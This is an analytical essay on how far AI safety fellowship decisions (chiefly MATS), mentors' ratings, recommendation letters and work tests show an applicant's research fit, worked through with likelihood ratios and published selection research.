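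These results apply to earlier selection methods, because MATS had no mentors' ratings for the summer 2026 cohort when the analysis appeared in May. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* describes applying a simple version of the new language-model grading to earlier applicants. That version explained about 5% of the variance in mentors' ratings, compared with 17% for the reviewers' scores. However, it used only counts of skills at each level instead of the full composite, and the analysis includes a warning not to trust the comparison. So there is good evidence that the new composite predicts which applicants streams want, but none yet that it predicts who does good research.

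### Returning applicants

Rejected applicants can reapply to MATS, which began moving to three fellowships a year with its autumn 2026 cohort. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* compares 567 summer 2026 applicants who had applied before with 1,633 who had not. Among returning applicants, 15.2% were ranked by at least one stream, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Returning applicants made up 86 of the 188 people ranked.

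The analysis attributes most of this gap to the early stages, because the gap narrows to 25.9% against 14.6% among empirical-track finalists. But its figures suggest that the final stage mattered at least as much. Returning applicants were about 1.6 times as likely as first-timers to become empirical-track finalists, and returning finalists were about 1.8 times as likely as first-time finalists to get a ranking. The two groups of finalists had almost the same average composite (2.51 and 2.44), so streams saw something in the returning applicants that the composite did not measure.

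Repeat applicants may have become better researchers since their last attempt, learned what a good application looks like, or met some of the mentors. Or reapplying may have made no difference to their chances, and people who came close the first time were more likely to try again. The form recorded only whether people had applied before, not the outcome, so the group could include former fellows.

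If people improve between attempts, Ana can raise her chances by spending that time on research and applying again. If only the stronger candidates come back, her chances could be no better the second time. MATS could begin to distinguish these explanations by matching each person's old and new applications and checking whether their grades had risen. Many successful applicants needed more than one attempt, but 85% of all returning applicants were not ranked by any stream.

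### What an offer or a rejection is worth

In an invented example, 30% of a fellowship's applicants are well suited, and the fellowship admits 20% of them and 4% of everyone else. Its overall admission rate is 8.8%, close to the 8.6% of applicants whom MATS streams ranked in summer 2026.

An offer from this fellowship has a likelihood ratio of 20% divided by 4%, or 5. If Ana starts with a 30% chance of being well suited, or odds of 3 to 7, an offer raises her odds to 15 to 7, a chance of 68%. A rejection has a likelihood ratio of 80% divided by 96%, or 0.83, and lowers her chance only to 26%. Almost nine independent rejections would be needed to cancel one offer. Five rejections would lower her chance from 30% to 15% if they were independent, and by less if the same weak application or shared opinions caused several of them.

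These numbers assume that selection is fairly accurate. On bell-curve assumptions, they require a validity of about 0.5, which is higher than that of a structured interview. If selection is less accurate, Ana should change her mind less in response to either decision. With a validity of 0.3 and the same overall admission rate, an offer would raise her chance to about 51% and a rejection would lower it to 28%.

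A rejection is also weaker evidence when more people apply for the same places. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 878 completed applications for cohort 7.0 and 2,210 for summer 2026, although the number of places also grew. If extra competition halved the two chances of admission to 10% and 2%, an offer would still have a likelihood ratio of 5, but a rejection's would rise to 0.92, which is almost no evidence.

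Ana can learn more from a rejection if she knows at which stage it happened. Suppose 60% of well-suited applicants reach the final stage, compared with 30% of the others. An early rejection then has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 divided by 0.70, which lowers her probability of being well suited from 30% to 20%. Reaching the final stage and failing there has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 divided by 0.26, which raises the probability from 30% to 40%, so a late rejection should leave her more confident than she was before she applied.

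A rejection is based on an application, which may describe the person badly. In the forum post *The Application is not the Applicant*, a reviewer recalls a hiring round in which everyone who missed the interview stage could have a feedback conversation. Some of them would easily have been among the top few candidates if their applications had represented them better. The post explains that reviewers have too little time and more reason to avoid admitting a weak candidate than to avoid missing a good one, so early on they tend to look for reasons to reject. An offer from such a process is therefore much stronger evidence about a candidate than a rejection is. Ryan Kidd, who co-founded and runs MATS, has likewise written that many of the people it rejects are very proficient researchers or engineers, some with AI safety experience.

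Yeedrag's applications show how much results can vary for one person. With the same résumé, yeedrag received offers from two AI safety fellowships, Astra and ERA, and rejections from MATS and another programme, MARS. None of the MARS projects had interested yeedrag much, so that rejection may have reflected a poor match. Earlier, every project at SPAR, a part-time online programme, had rejected yeedrag. Two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag were surprised and got in touch. There had been a misunderstanding about how the selection worked, and yeedrag joined the programme after all. Someone with the same abilities who had applied only to MATS and MARS would have received only rejections, though this is the record of a single, successful applicant.

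### What happens to fellows afterwards

Mentors' ratings stop at the end of a fellowship, but publications can be tracked for longer. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* tracks papers by past MATS fellows. Among the 42 people whose last cohort was 6.0, 26 had published at least one paper. Among the 87 from cohort 9.0, only 12 had, but they'd had about six months to publish, compared with about two years for the earlier group.

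In four cohorts, application features predicted who would publish, with AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78. These figures are inflated because the analysis tested each model on the same people used to build it. One cohort had only 21 people, and a model with several features can separate a group that small fairly well by chance. In the two cohorts that had a reviewers' score for past publications, that score contributed most to the predictions. People who have published before tend to publish again, but that is a poor test of whether their research is good.

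MATS's most recent full report on what its alumni are doing appears to be from 2024, and Kidd wrote in 2026 that the programme was working on an update. In the 2024 survey, 72 people replied, 46% of the alumni of the first four MATS programmes. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment, either in a job or internship or independently. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the other alumni were doing so, to 90%, if all of them were. In its advertisement for the summer 2026 cohort, MATS wrote that about 80% of its alumni, out of 446 fellows, were working directly in AI safety or security.

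Even an accurate figure would be weak evidence that MATS had picked the right people, since the fellowship itself helps them find work. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports a voluntary 2025 survey in which 32 alumni said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their résumé, 24 mentioned professional connections, and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. An applicant who narrowly missed a place would have gained none of these advantages, so if the successful applicant later has a better job, the difference may come from the fellowship rather than from ability.

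### The missing comparison with rejected applicants

Separating the two would require data on people who did not get in. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, looked for such data from 17 programmes, including MATS, Astra, ERA and SPAR. Thomas-Walters used AI to search the programmes' publications, then checked every figure against the original page.

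None of the 17 programmes had published a comparison group or followed up the people it rejected. None had decided how it would measure success before a cohort began. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them relied on participants' guesses. LASR Labs, a research programme, advertised that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it had published no impact report.

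Thomas-Walters is mainly concerned with whether the programmes do any good. In the 2024 MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. People that motivated might well have entered the field anyway, so the programme's apparent success could come from whom it selected. Because of the same gap in the data, someone judging their own fit has no real figures to replace the invented 20% and 4% in Ana's example.

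Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety sooner, and does not claim that all of them would otherwise have stayed out. He pointed to the 2024 survey, in which 78% of respondents said their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS. Another commenter suggested that MATS choose at random among its best applicants for one round to get a clean comparison. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, that weaker choices would waste the time of scarce senior researchers, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. He thinks the field has too little time before transformative AI to use a cohort this way.

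These are serious objections to random admission, but they do not apply to the study Thomas-Walters had proposed, which uses decisions programmes have already made. It would compare people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed, a method called a regression discontinuity design. If scores near the cutoff are mostly noise, the two groups should be about equally able, and any later difference is probably due to the programme. The main outcome would be whether each person was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure. Researchers could find most of this on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings without a survey, though programmes would need applicants' consent or another documented legal basis for using their scores.

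The MATS waiting list seems to be a natural group of near misses, but a study with about 60 people on each side could easily miss a real difference. If 60% of one group and 80% of the other worked in safety jobs, the study would have roughly a 70% chance of detecting the difference. If the shares were 70% and 80%, the chance would be only 25%. Thomas-Walters therefore recommends pooling data from several programmes. MATS also has no single cutoff for offers, since each stream makes its own list, so the method would fit better at the earlier stage, where most decisions depend on the composite score.

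Another objection, from someone who had worked with the training programme ML4Good, was that near-miss studies never compare the strongest candidates with anyone. In their experience, the fifteenth and sixteenth candidates are about equally good, but the top three often achieve more than the other twelve combined. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding people are also the most likely to succeed without a fellowship.

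A near-miss study would show how much a fellowship helps people at the borderline. To find out how accurate rejections are, researchers would need to follow rejected applicants with both high and low scores. None of them received the fellowship, so if the higher scorers later did better research, the scores must have measured something real. The same records could show how many low scorers went on to do excellent work. ML4Good published its own impact assessment after reading the audit, and says it will aim to follow up rejected applicants or add another comparison group for its next cohort.

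## What mentors' ratings and comments reveal

If Ana wins a fellowship place, her mentor will soon know more about her work than anyone who read her application. The mentor sees what she does when an experiment fails, how she takes criticism and whether she finishes what she starts. In MATS's summer 2023 programme, mentors often had only one or two hours a week to talk with their fellows, according to a retrospective by Rocket, Gil and colleagues at MATS. Over the eight-week research phase, that comes to 8 to 16 hours, which is at least 48 times the ten minutes Berkeley's reviewers are expected to spend on a PhD application, but at most a twentieth of a full-time fellow's working hours. The mentor has to infer the rest from results and what the fellow reports.

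### What stays hidden from a mentor

A mentor who gives Ana a well-chosen research question learns little about her ability to choose one. About a quarter of the summer 2023 fellows had total control over their research direction, another quarter picked a project from a list or had one assigned, and the rest were somewhere in between. About half of the fellows said their mentor discussed the project only at a high level. Those mentors may have learned a lot about a fellow's judgment but little about the quality of the fellow's code.

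Even a very attentive mentor sees Ana work on only one topic under one person's supervision, and can't observe how she would do on another topic or alone. Part of what looks like her ability may come from the supervision. Beth Barnes writes in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* that when she tried out candidates as a manager, their performance seemed to depend heavily on whether they worked from the office and how much energy she had put into managing them. She would have liked to try everyone in their best conditions but did not have the time.

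Fellows could also be reluctant to admit difficulties, Rocket and colleagues found, because mentors help decide who continues in the programme and funders may ask for mentors' opinions. In summer 2023, MATS offered fellows coaches who did not share what they heard with the fellows' evaluators. For the next cohort, it replaced the coaches with research managers, who also helped mentors follow the projects. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, one mentor says that a research manager's weekly meetings with a fellow brought up small problems and dissatisfactions that the mentor would otherwise have missed or noticed much later.

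### Four ratings or one overall impression

MATS mentors rate skill, execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment, and these four ratings may reflect four judgments or only one. The table shows the average of the four ratings, from *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, and how strongly they correlate, from *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* Both sources are parts of the unsigned 2026 analysis.

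| Cohort | Fellows | Mean rating out of 10 | Range of the middle half | Variance in the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 95 | 7.20 | 6.38 to 8.12 | 62% |
| 7.0 | 76 | 7.34 | 6.50 to 8.00 | 60% |
| 8.0 | 106 | 7.16 | 6.56 to 7.75 | 66% |
| 9.0 | 93 | 7.52 | 6.75 to 8.25 | 69% |

The first factor is the weighted average of the four ratings that captures the most variation between fellows. It would capture about 25% of that variation if the ratings were unrelated and 100% if they were identical. Shares of 60% to 69% mean that pairs of ratings correlate at about 0.5 to 0.6 on average.

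The analysis calls this a halo effect, in which a judge's general impression of someone influences every specific rating. It concludes that mentors rate fellows on a single scale of overall quality and that the remaining factors are too small to interpret. However, the second factor explains about 10% to 15% of the variance according to the text, but 21% to 23% in every cohort according to the table. If mentors were making only one judgment, the second factor should explain little more than the third and fourth, which explain between 4% and 11%.

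The figures are consistent with the ratings forming two pairs, with correlations of about 0.7 within each pair and 0.4 between them. The analysis does not report which ratings go together, but a natural guess is that skill goes with execution, and knowledge of AI safety with commitment to it. If that is right, mentors are making two overlapping judgments, about how good a researcher the fellow is and about how much the fellow knows and cares about AI safety.

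Mentors' ratings may rise together because the qualities they measure are correlated, rather than because of a halo effect. Able fellows may both learn about AI safety faster and run better experiments, and committed fellows may get more done because they work harder.

Differences in strictness between mentors could also produce the overlap. Suppose the four qualities are unrelated among fellows, each with a standard deviation of one point, and that half the mentors add a point to every rating while the other half subtract one. The ratings would then correlate at 0.5, and the first factor would account for 62.5% of the variance, which is within the range MATS observed. The analysis pools fellows from many mentors, and its description of the method doesn't mention any correction for strictness.

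Ratings from a second, independent mentor would help to separate these explanations. If one mentor's skill ratings correlated as strongly with the other mentor's commitment ratings as with their own, skill and commitment would really be related. A correlation close to zero between mentors would mean that the overlap came from the mentors' general impressions or their strictness. But a fellow usually has a single mentor or team. Where someone had several evaluations, the analysis averaged them, which removed the disagreement this test depends on.

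Until someone runs such a test, Ana should count four high ratings from one mentor as one or two pieces of favorable evidence. A large gap between the ratings deserves more attention. If her mentor gives her 9 for skill and 5 for knowledge of AI safety, a good general impression of her can't explain the 5.

### Generous scores

A rating of 7 out of 10 was below the median in all four cohorts, so it is less favorable than it sounds. Mentors were at least as generous in older MATS ratings. For 94% of summer 2023 fellows, mentors rated their enthusiasm for the fellow continuing their research at 7 or more, and the average in winter 2023-24 was 8.1.

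The wording of the winter scale encouraged high scores. A 10 meant the mentor very strongly believed the fellow should receive support to continue, a 5 meant a moderate preference for the fellow continuing, and a 1 meant it would be fine if the fellow stopped. The scale had no score for mentors who thought a fellow should stop.

Many of these fellows may have deserved their scores, since MATS had accepted only about 15% of applicants. But halfway through the winter programme, mentors also gave fellows an average of 7.4 for technical depth. On the scale fellows used to rate their own technical depth, 5 meant average for a researcher in the field. If mentors used the same definition, they rated the typical newcomer well above the typical researcher. Mentors also tended to rate fellows' depth and breadth of knowledge higher than the fellows rated themselves. That could support Lawrence Chan's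 view that newcomers underrate themselves, but generous marking would produce the same result.

When almost every fellow gets a good score, a good score is weak evidence of research fit. In summer 2023, mentors gave 94% of fellows a 7 or more. Suppose that half of the fellows were well suited to research, and that mentors gave 7 or more to 98% of them and to 90% of the others. The 98% and 90% are invented, but they match the 94% overall. A score of 7 or more would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.09 and raise Ana's chance of being well suited from 50% to 52%. A lower score would have a likelihood ratio of 0.2 and reduce her chance to 17%. Ana would learn more from a 10 than from a 7 if her mentor rarely gives a 10.

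Average ratings changed little between cohorts 6.0 and 9.0, even though MATS began reviewing applications centrally for cohort 9.0. According to the analysis, this suggests that the new process did not select visibly stronger fellows. But mentors may rate fellows relative to the rest of their cohort, in which case the average would stay the same even if the whole cohort were stronger. A rating is therefore better evidence of how Ana compares with current fellows than of whether she meets a fixed standard.

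### Research-plan scores and mentors' ratings

MATS fellows also write a research plan during the programme, and people other than their mentor grade it. In summer 2023, the graders were one member of staff and seven former fellows. The plan described a risk from AI, how the research could reduce it, and what the fellow would do. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, another part of the 2026 analysis, compares the grades with mentors' average ratings:

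| Cohort | Fellows | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 72 | 0.23 |
| 8.0 | 98 | 0.11 |
| 9.0 | 86 | 0.06 |

The difference between correlations of 0.23 and 0.06 could easily arise by chance in groups this small, although the analysis describes the agreement as decreasing. The average correlation, weighted by group size, is about 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 0.25.

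Errors in both measures weaken the correlation, but only very large errors could make it this low on their own. If the grades and the ratings each had a reliability of 0.6, a correlation of 0.13 would imply that the underlying qualities correlate at only about 0.2. More probably, the graders and the mentors were mostly judging different things. In winter 2023-24, 60 of the 100 marks for a plan were for explaining the risk and how the research would help, which a fellow can do well without being good at experiments. MATS also used the grades to decide who could stay for an extension, so fellows who did not want to stay had less reason to work on their plans.

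The grades were no better at predicting publications. Their correlations with whether fellows published and how many papers they produced were between −0.04 and 0.08 in all three cohorts. Fellows in cohort 9.0 had little time to publish, but those in the earlier cohorts had longer. The analysis recommends that MATS keep the plans as a useful exercise and rely on mentors' ratings to judge how well fellows did. That seems reasonable, but the weak agreement between the grades and the mentors' ratings does not show which is the better measure.

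### Mentors' forecasts and what fellows did later

Mentors' judgments matter to Ana mainly as forecasts. In winter 2023-24, MATS asked mentors what each fellow could probably achieve in the next year "if they wanted to". The mentors thought that 43 of the 56 fellows they evaluated could publish a first-author paper at a top conference, 23 could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and 9 could found a new AI safety research organisation.

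The retrospective appeared too early to check these forecasts, which are also hard to disprove because a fellow who never published may not have wanted to. Still, publication records allow a rough comparison. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* covers 51 people whose last cohort was 5.0 or 5.1, which appear to be this programme and its extension. About two years later, 33 of them (65%) had published at least one paper of any kind. Mentors had thought that 77% of fellows could publish a first-author paper at a top conference within one year. The forecasts look too optimistic, although the two groups differ because the 51 exclude anyone who joined a later cohort.

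Mentors could be too optimistic about every fellow and still rank them correctly. To check the ranking, MATS would have to compare the publication records of the 43 fellows whom mentors expected to be able to publish with those of the other 13. It could do the same for later cohorts using mentors' ratings. The main findings of *MATS fellow selection* do not include this comparison, although the analysis uses both mentors' ratings and publication records.

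An anonymous senior researcher who scored 60 junior people compared early judgments with later ones. The average score rose by only 0.05 points, so the researcher had not been too generous or too harsh overall, but individual scores moved much more. If each set of scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, which is plausible given the range the researcher used, the correlation between first impressions and later opinions would be about 0.44. It would be nearly zero if the standard deviation were 1.0 and almost 0.6 if it were 1.5.

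People who made the best first impressions mostly stayed at the same level or dropped slightly, while those with low scores tended to rise and varied much more. Regression to the mean would produce both trends. The researcher had not spotted the two people who now ranked highest, and admitted to being bad at identifying great people from one meeting. The researcher thought that even the people who had started high and stayed there were likely to be hired by an AI safety organisation but unlikely to become top researchers. On rereading the notes, the researcher thought even the hiring prediction was too optimistic.

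Knowing how people had turned out may have biased the remembered first impressions towards the outcome, so the original impressions may have been less accurate. A mentor who has worked with Ana for months should judge her more accurately than someone who met her once, but nobody seems to have repeated the exercise with mentors.

### How far two supervisors agree

Most fellows have only one mentor, so the best evidence on whether a second would agree comes from ordinary jobs. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combined 132 samples in which two supervisors rated the same employees. Their ratings correlated at 0.65 on average, with 0.57 for managerial jobs and 0.68 for others. An older paper, *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, estimated the correlation at 0.52. It also found that supervisors agreed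 with their own earlier ratings more than with one another's, so part of the disagreement comes from lasting differences in what they notice or value.

If one supervisor places Ana one standard deviation above average, at about the 84th percentile, a correlation of 0.65 between supervisors' ratings means that a second supervisor would on average place her at about the 74th. The second supervisor would still rate her above average about 80% of the time. Averaging both ratings raises the reliability from 0.65 to 0.79.

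Two research mentors might agree less than this. Supervisors at the same company usually watch someone do the same job and may discuss that person with each other. An interpretability mentor and a control mentor would see Ana do different work, so their ratings would also differ because she fits one direction better than the other.

### Recommendation letters and withheld criticism

Mentors often give their opinions to employers and admissions committees in letters of recommendation. *A Meta-analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions* (Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones, 2014) combined earlier studies and found that letters were weakly but positively correlated with several measures of later performance. Letters added little predictive value beyond test scores and grades, except that they slightly improved predictions of who would finish a graduate degree, which depends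 heavily on motivation. *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (NeoAcademic, 2014) points out that most of the estimates came from only five or six studies and none from more than 16.

Letters may predict research performance better when the writer has watched the person do research. Hall, O'Connell and Cook (2017), in *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, followed 280 biomedical PhD students at the University of North Carolina. Each had submitted three letters, usually from former research supervisors, and each letter writer also gave an overall rating from "exceptional" down to "below average". Seventy-eight students received at least two "exceptional" ratings and none below "outstanding". They later published an average of 1.92 first-author papers, compared with 1.15 for students whose ratings averaged "outstanding" and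 1.13 for those with lower ratings. Test scores, grades and months of research experience did not predict the number of papers. Neither did the average score from about five half-hour interviews with academic staff, although the study had interview scores for only 142 students.

Hall and colleagues could follow only students who were admitted and chose to attend, so range restriction may have hidden real links with grades or interviews. But the letters still predicted publications, even though they had also influenced admission. This supports giving more weight to a mentor who has seen months of Ana's work than to an interviewer. The useful information also seems to lie at the top of the scale, above "outstanding", because students with that average published no more than those with weaker letters. The groups overlapped a lot, though. The number of papers in the best-rated group had a standard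 deviation of 1.6, so many students with excellent letters published little.

A similar pattern appears among economists. Hirtle and Kovner (2024), in *Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students*, analysed about 6,400 letters for more than 2,200 candidates. Candidates whose letters recommended them to a "top" department were more likely to get a first job in one and published more in leading journals over the next three years, even after adjustment for field and university. The letters may have caused some of this, since a recommendation can help someone get a better job, and a better job can help them publish. Letters for Asian candidates were 25% to 40% less likely than those for white candidates to contain such a recommendation, and letters for women were 8% to 15% less likely than those for men. The lack of such a recommendation is therefore not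 always a judgment about ability.

Strong criticism is rare in letters, partly because people choose their referees and many referees would rather decline than write a weak letter. When a referee does express a reservation, it is worth taking seriously. *What aspects of letters of recommendation predict performance in medical school?* (2014) found that very few features of letters predicted how students would do, but less than positive comments were associated with finishing near the bottom of the class.

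Mentors have similar reasons to soften what they tell a fellow directly. They may want to keep a good working relationship, and criticism is unpleasant to give. If Ana asks whether her mentor could write her a strong letter and the mentor hesitates, she may learn more from that hesitation than from several months of encouragement.

### Questions that draw out more information

A mentor who is asked "How am I doing?" may give a general compliment to be kind. Ana will learn more from questions that such a compliment wouldn't answer.

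Ana could ask, "Of the people you have supervised at my stage, how many were stronger?" Even a mentor who gives everyone 8 out of 10 would have to rank some above others to answer. The study of medical-school letters found that being called "the best" among one's peers was associated with later election to an honour society. *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) found that in economics PhD admissions, evaluations from referees who had written several letters were more informative than those from referees who had written only one. Ana should also ask how many people the mentor is comparing her with, since third of twenty is much better than third of four. A first-time mentor may have no other mentees to compare her with, but could instead say how she differs from colleagues at the same stage.

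A probability is harder to inflate if the outcome can be checked later. Ana might ask, "If I work on this full-time, how likely am I to have a first-author paper at a major conference within 18 months?" rather than whether she could publish a good paper. She should also ask for the same figure for a typical fellow. If the mentor says 30% for a typical fellow and 50% for her, her odds are about 2.3 times as high. This comparison is more useful than the 50% alone, because a mentor who is too optimistic about everyone will probably overstate both numbers.

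To learn which work suits her, Ana needs her mentor to compare how she does at two kinds of work. She could ask, "Compared with other fellows, am I better at designing experiments or at building the tools to run them?" The mentor's strictness affects both sides equally, and having to choose makes it harder to rate everything the same. But the mentor should have seen her do both. An interpretability mentor who has never seen her work on control can only guess which field suits her better, so she would need to do a small control project and have someone from that field judge it.

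Finally, Ana can ask whether the mentor would take her on again. In winter 2023-24, 95% of MATS mentors said that time spent on another fellow would take away from their own projects, so a sincere yes means the mentor is willing to give up some of that work for her. A no is harder to interpret, because the mentor may lack money or time, or may be changing research direction. Ana can rule out some of these reasons by asking, "If you had funding and one free place next year, would you offer it to me before looking at other applicants?" If the answer is still no, she should ask what the mentor would want to see before offering her a place.

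## What work tests, work trials and job offers measure

A mentor has months to form an opinion of Ana, but an employer who has never worked with her has to rely on a work test, a work trial or the opinion of someone who knows her. Tests and trials differ most in how many hours of her work the assessor sees.

Timed tests are the shortest of these assessments. Applicants for the winter 2027 cohort of MATS took a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning, and those who advanced on the empirical track could expect a coding assessment of three to five hours. A take-home test lasts about as long as the coding assessment, but candidates do it unsupervised on their own computers. Some mentors ask for a whole project. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, asks applicants to spend 12 to 20 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and write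 up what they learned (*Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, 2025). About 32 applicants then join his five-week online trial, which ends with two weeks of full-time research in pairs. A MATS fellowship itself lasts 12 weeks at 40 hours a week, or 480 hours, according to the program's *Frequently asked questions*.

Applicants often spend far more hours on an application than anyone observes. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026), a successful applicant reports spending 35 to 40 hours on one application, including about four on tests and 20 to 25 on essays for nine streams, eight of which rejected the applicant. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) lists 17.5 hours for the Astra fellowship, including 12 on work tests and a research assessment. For the assessment, yeedrag received a topic, ran experiments and prepared a 30-minute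 presentation within five hours. The application to ERA, another fellowship, took 3.5 hours and involved a form, two interviews and references, but no work test. Both fellowships made yeedrag an offer, but Astra based its offer on much more evidence of research ability.

### Evidence from ordinary jobs

Psychologists have compared hiring methods for about a century. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, summarised 85 years of this research, and work samples, in which candidates do part of the job, came out slightly ahead of structured interviews. Sackett and co-authors revised the estimates in 2022. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, set the old and new figures side by side:

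| Method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, revised | Low end across studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

In about one setting in ten, validity is below the figure in the last column. Structured interviews predict best on average, but they vary so much that a poor one can predict less well than a typical work sample.

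Most of the change comes from how researchers correct for range restriction. Earlier reviews estimated the restriction from studies that had tested job applicants, then applied the same correction to studies of existing employees, which made up about 80% of the total. Employers had usually hired those employees by other methods, so there was little restriction to correct. For example, a correlation of 0.25 should be raised to 0.36 if selection shrank the spread of scores by a third, but the corrected figure should stay close to 0.25 if selection barely changed the spread.

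Oh, Le and Roth object that range restriction can matter among existing employees too. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can, if employers hired at most a tenth of applicants and chose them by a method that correlated above 0.70 with the one under study, but they think few studies meet those conditions. Their figures imply that someone who scores above average on a work sample has about a 61% chance of being an above-average employee, compared with 68% under the 1998 figure.

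Employers can predict performance better by combining methods. In the revised data, a weighted combination of six methods, including structured interviews, mental ability tests and questions about past experience, had a validity of 0.61. So Ana should trust a decision more if it drew on several kinds of evidence than if it depended on one test.

### Why research is harder to sample

Work samples ought to predict performance because the test is part of the job. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) traces this argument to Wernimont and Campbell, who proposed in 1968 that employers first look for past examples of the required behaviour from a candidate, and use a work sample if they find none. By that reasoning, a research project Ana has already led is better evidence than a work test lasting a few hours.

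A test lasting a few hours leaves out much of what researchers do. Nanda distinguishes everyday coding and execution from research taste, which includes choosing a good problem, abandoning a dead end and designing an experiment that settles a question. He thinks people acquire taste slowly because they get poor feedback on such decisions, but can use it very quickly. A short test can therefore ask for these decisions. They are hard to grade, however, because the grader has had the same poor feedback. When the US Army tested soldiers in the 1980s by having them repair a broken radio, an observer could tick off each correct step, though nobody has such a checklist for judging whether a research direction will prove fruitful.

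Sackett and colleagues also distinguish maximum performance, which people reach when they try as hard as they can, from typical performance. The radio test measured maximum performance, and a five-hour test with a fellowship at stake probably does too. Ana's research output will depend more on her typical performance in an ordinary week, when nobody is grading her.

Sackett and colleagues point out that work samples suit people who already have the job's skills, and are generally unsuitable when employers expect to teach those skills after hiring. If Ana takes a work test on control before she has studied it, her score will reflect her inexperience as well as her fit.

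More hours help less if a candidate spends them all on one problem. Suppose luck matters so much that the result on any single research problem has a reliability of only 0.3. Four different problems would have a combined reliability of 4 × 0.3 / (1 + 3 × 0.3), or 0.63. A three-month fellowship offers many more hours than a test, but it may contain only one problem, and an unlucky choice of problem can spoil all those hours.

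### A timed test of research taste

For summer 2026, many MATS streams asked finalists to evaluate a research direction in a fictional scenario about nanobots. The successful applicant to the autumn cohort took a similar test of about 90 minutes, and had to propose hypotheses about a fictional AI scenario and decide which to follow up first. The test seemed to reward people who reasoned well without being overconfident or distracted by irrelevant details.

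*Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, part of the unsigned 2026 analysis of MATS selection, gives the results for 393 summer applicants:

| Grade | People | Average score | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

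The test had an AUC of 0.63 for predicting who would get a ranking, about the same as the composite application score (0.62). The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so they must have measured different things. Assuming normal distributions, using both would give an AUC of about 0.68, a more useful improvement than the analysis suggests.

The AUC of 0.63 compares test-takers only with one another. The analysis also treats it as inflated because test-takers had higher composite scores than the finalists who did not take the test, but if anything, the test-takers' similarity to one another should have lowered the AUC through range restriction.

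A more serious problem is that the streams probably saw the grades, since the analysis attributes the low ranking rate of flagged applicants to streams looking past their high scores. If so, some of the link between grades and rankings exists because mentors used the grades. The figures are good evidence that mentors value this kind of judgment, but they can't show whether high scorers go on to do better research. More than half of the people in the top grade also received no ranking.

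### A five-hour take-home test

Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran Megastream, one of the summer 2026 streams. They reviewed about 600 finalists and sent around 100 of them a five-hour research-engineering test that they had designed independently of MATS. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares the scores of the 87 people who completed the test with their earlier results. Test scores had a correlation of 0.05 with the composite (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.26) and 0.15 with CodeSignal, the commercial coding test (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.36).

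These 87 people had already passed several rounds of selection, so range restriction is severe. If selection had halved the spread, a correlation of 0.48 in the whole pool would have shrunk to 0.26, the top of the interval. The composite might therefore predict take-home scores fairly well among all applicants, or it might not predict them at all.

Even a firm result of zero would not show which measure was better. The take-home is another test, and nobody has compared its scores with later research, although the analysis describes the take-home as its cleanest external check.

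Megastream seems to have relied on the scores. The six people who received offers averaged 31.8, and the 80 it turned down after the test averaged 22.2. Twenty-nine per cent of those 80 still received a ranking from at least one stream, compared with 19% of all empirical-track finalists, probably because Megastream had invited strong applicants. If Ana fails a test like this, she learns how one team sees her engineering, but she may still be a better candidate for other streams than most finalists.

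### How AI assistance changes the tests

The 24 people whom MATS flagged for misusing AI on the research-taste test scored almost exactly as well as those who earned the top grade. Some of them may have been strong researchers anyway, but the most likely explanation is that AI could write excellent answers. MATS may also have missed some people. If it caught only half, about 24 more could be among the unflagged applicants, many of them near the top. Only 55 people earned the highest grade.

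Anthropic had the same problem with a take-home test for engineers who make code run faster on AI chips. Candidates optimise a program on a simulated chip and may use AI to do it (Hume, *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, 2026). More than 1,000 people have taken the test since early 2024. Anthropic hired several of its best performance engineers straight from undergraduate degrees because they did well on it.

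By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by leaving the whole task to Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude Opus 4 then beat nearly all of the candidates within the four-hour limit. Hume started a new version from the point where that model began to struggle, and cut the time limit to two hours. Some months later, Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score within the new limit.

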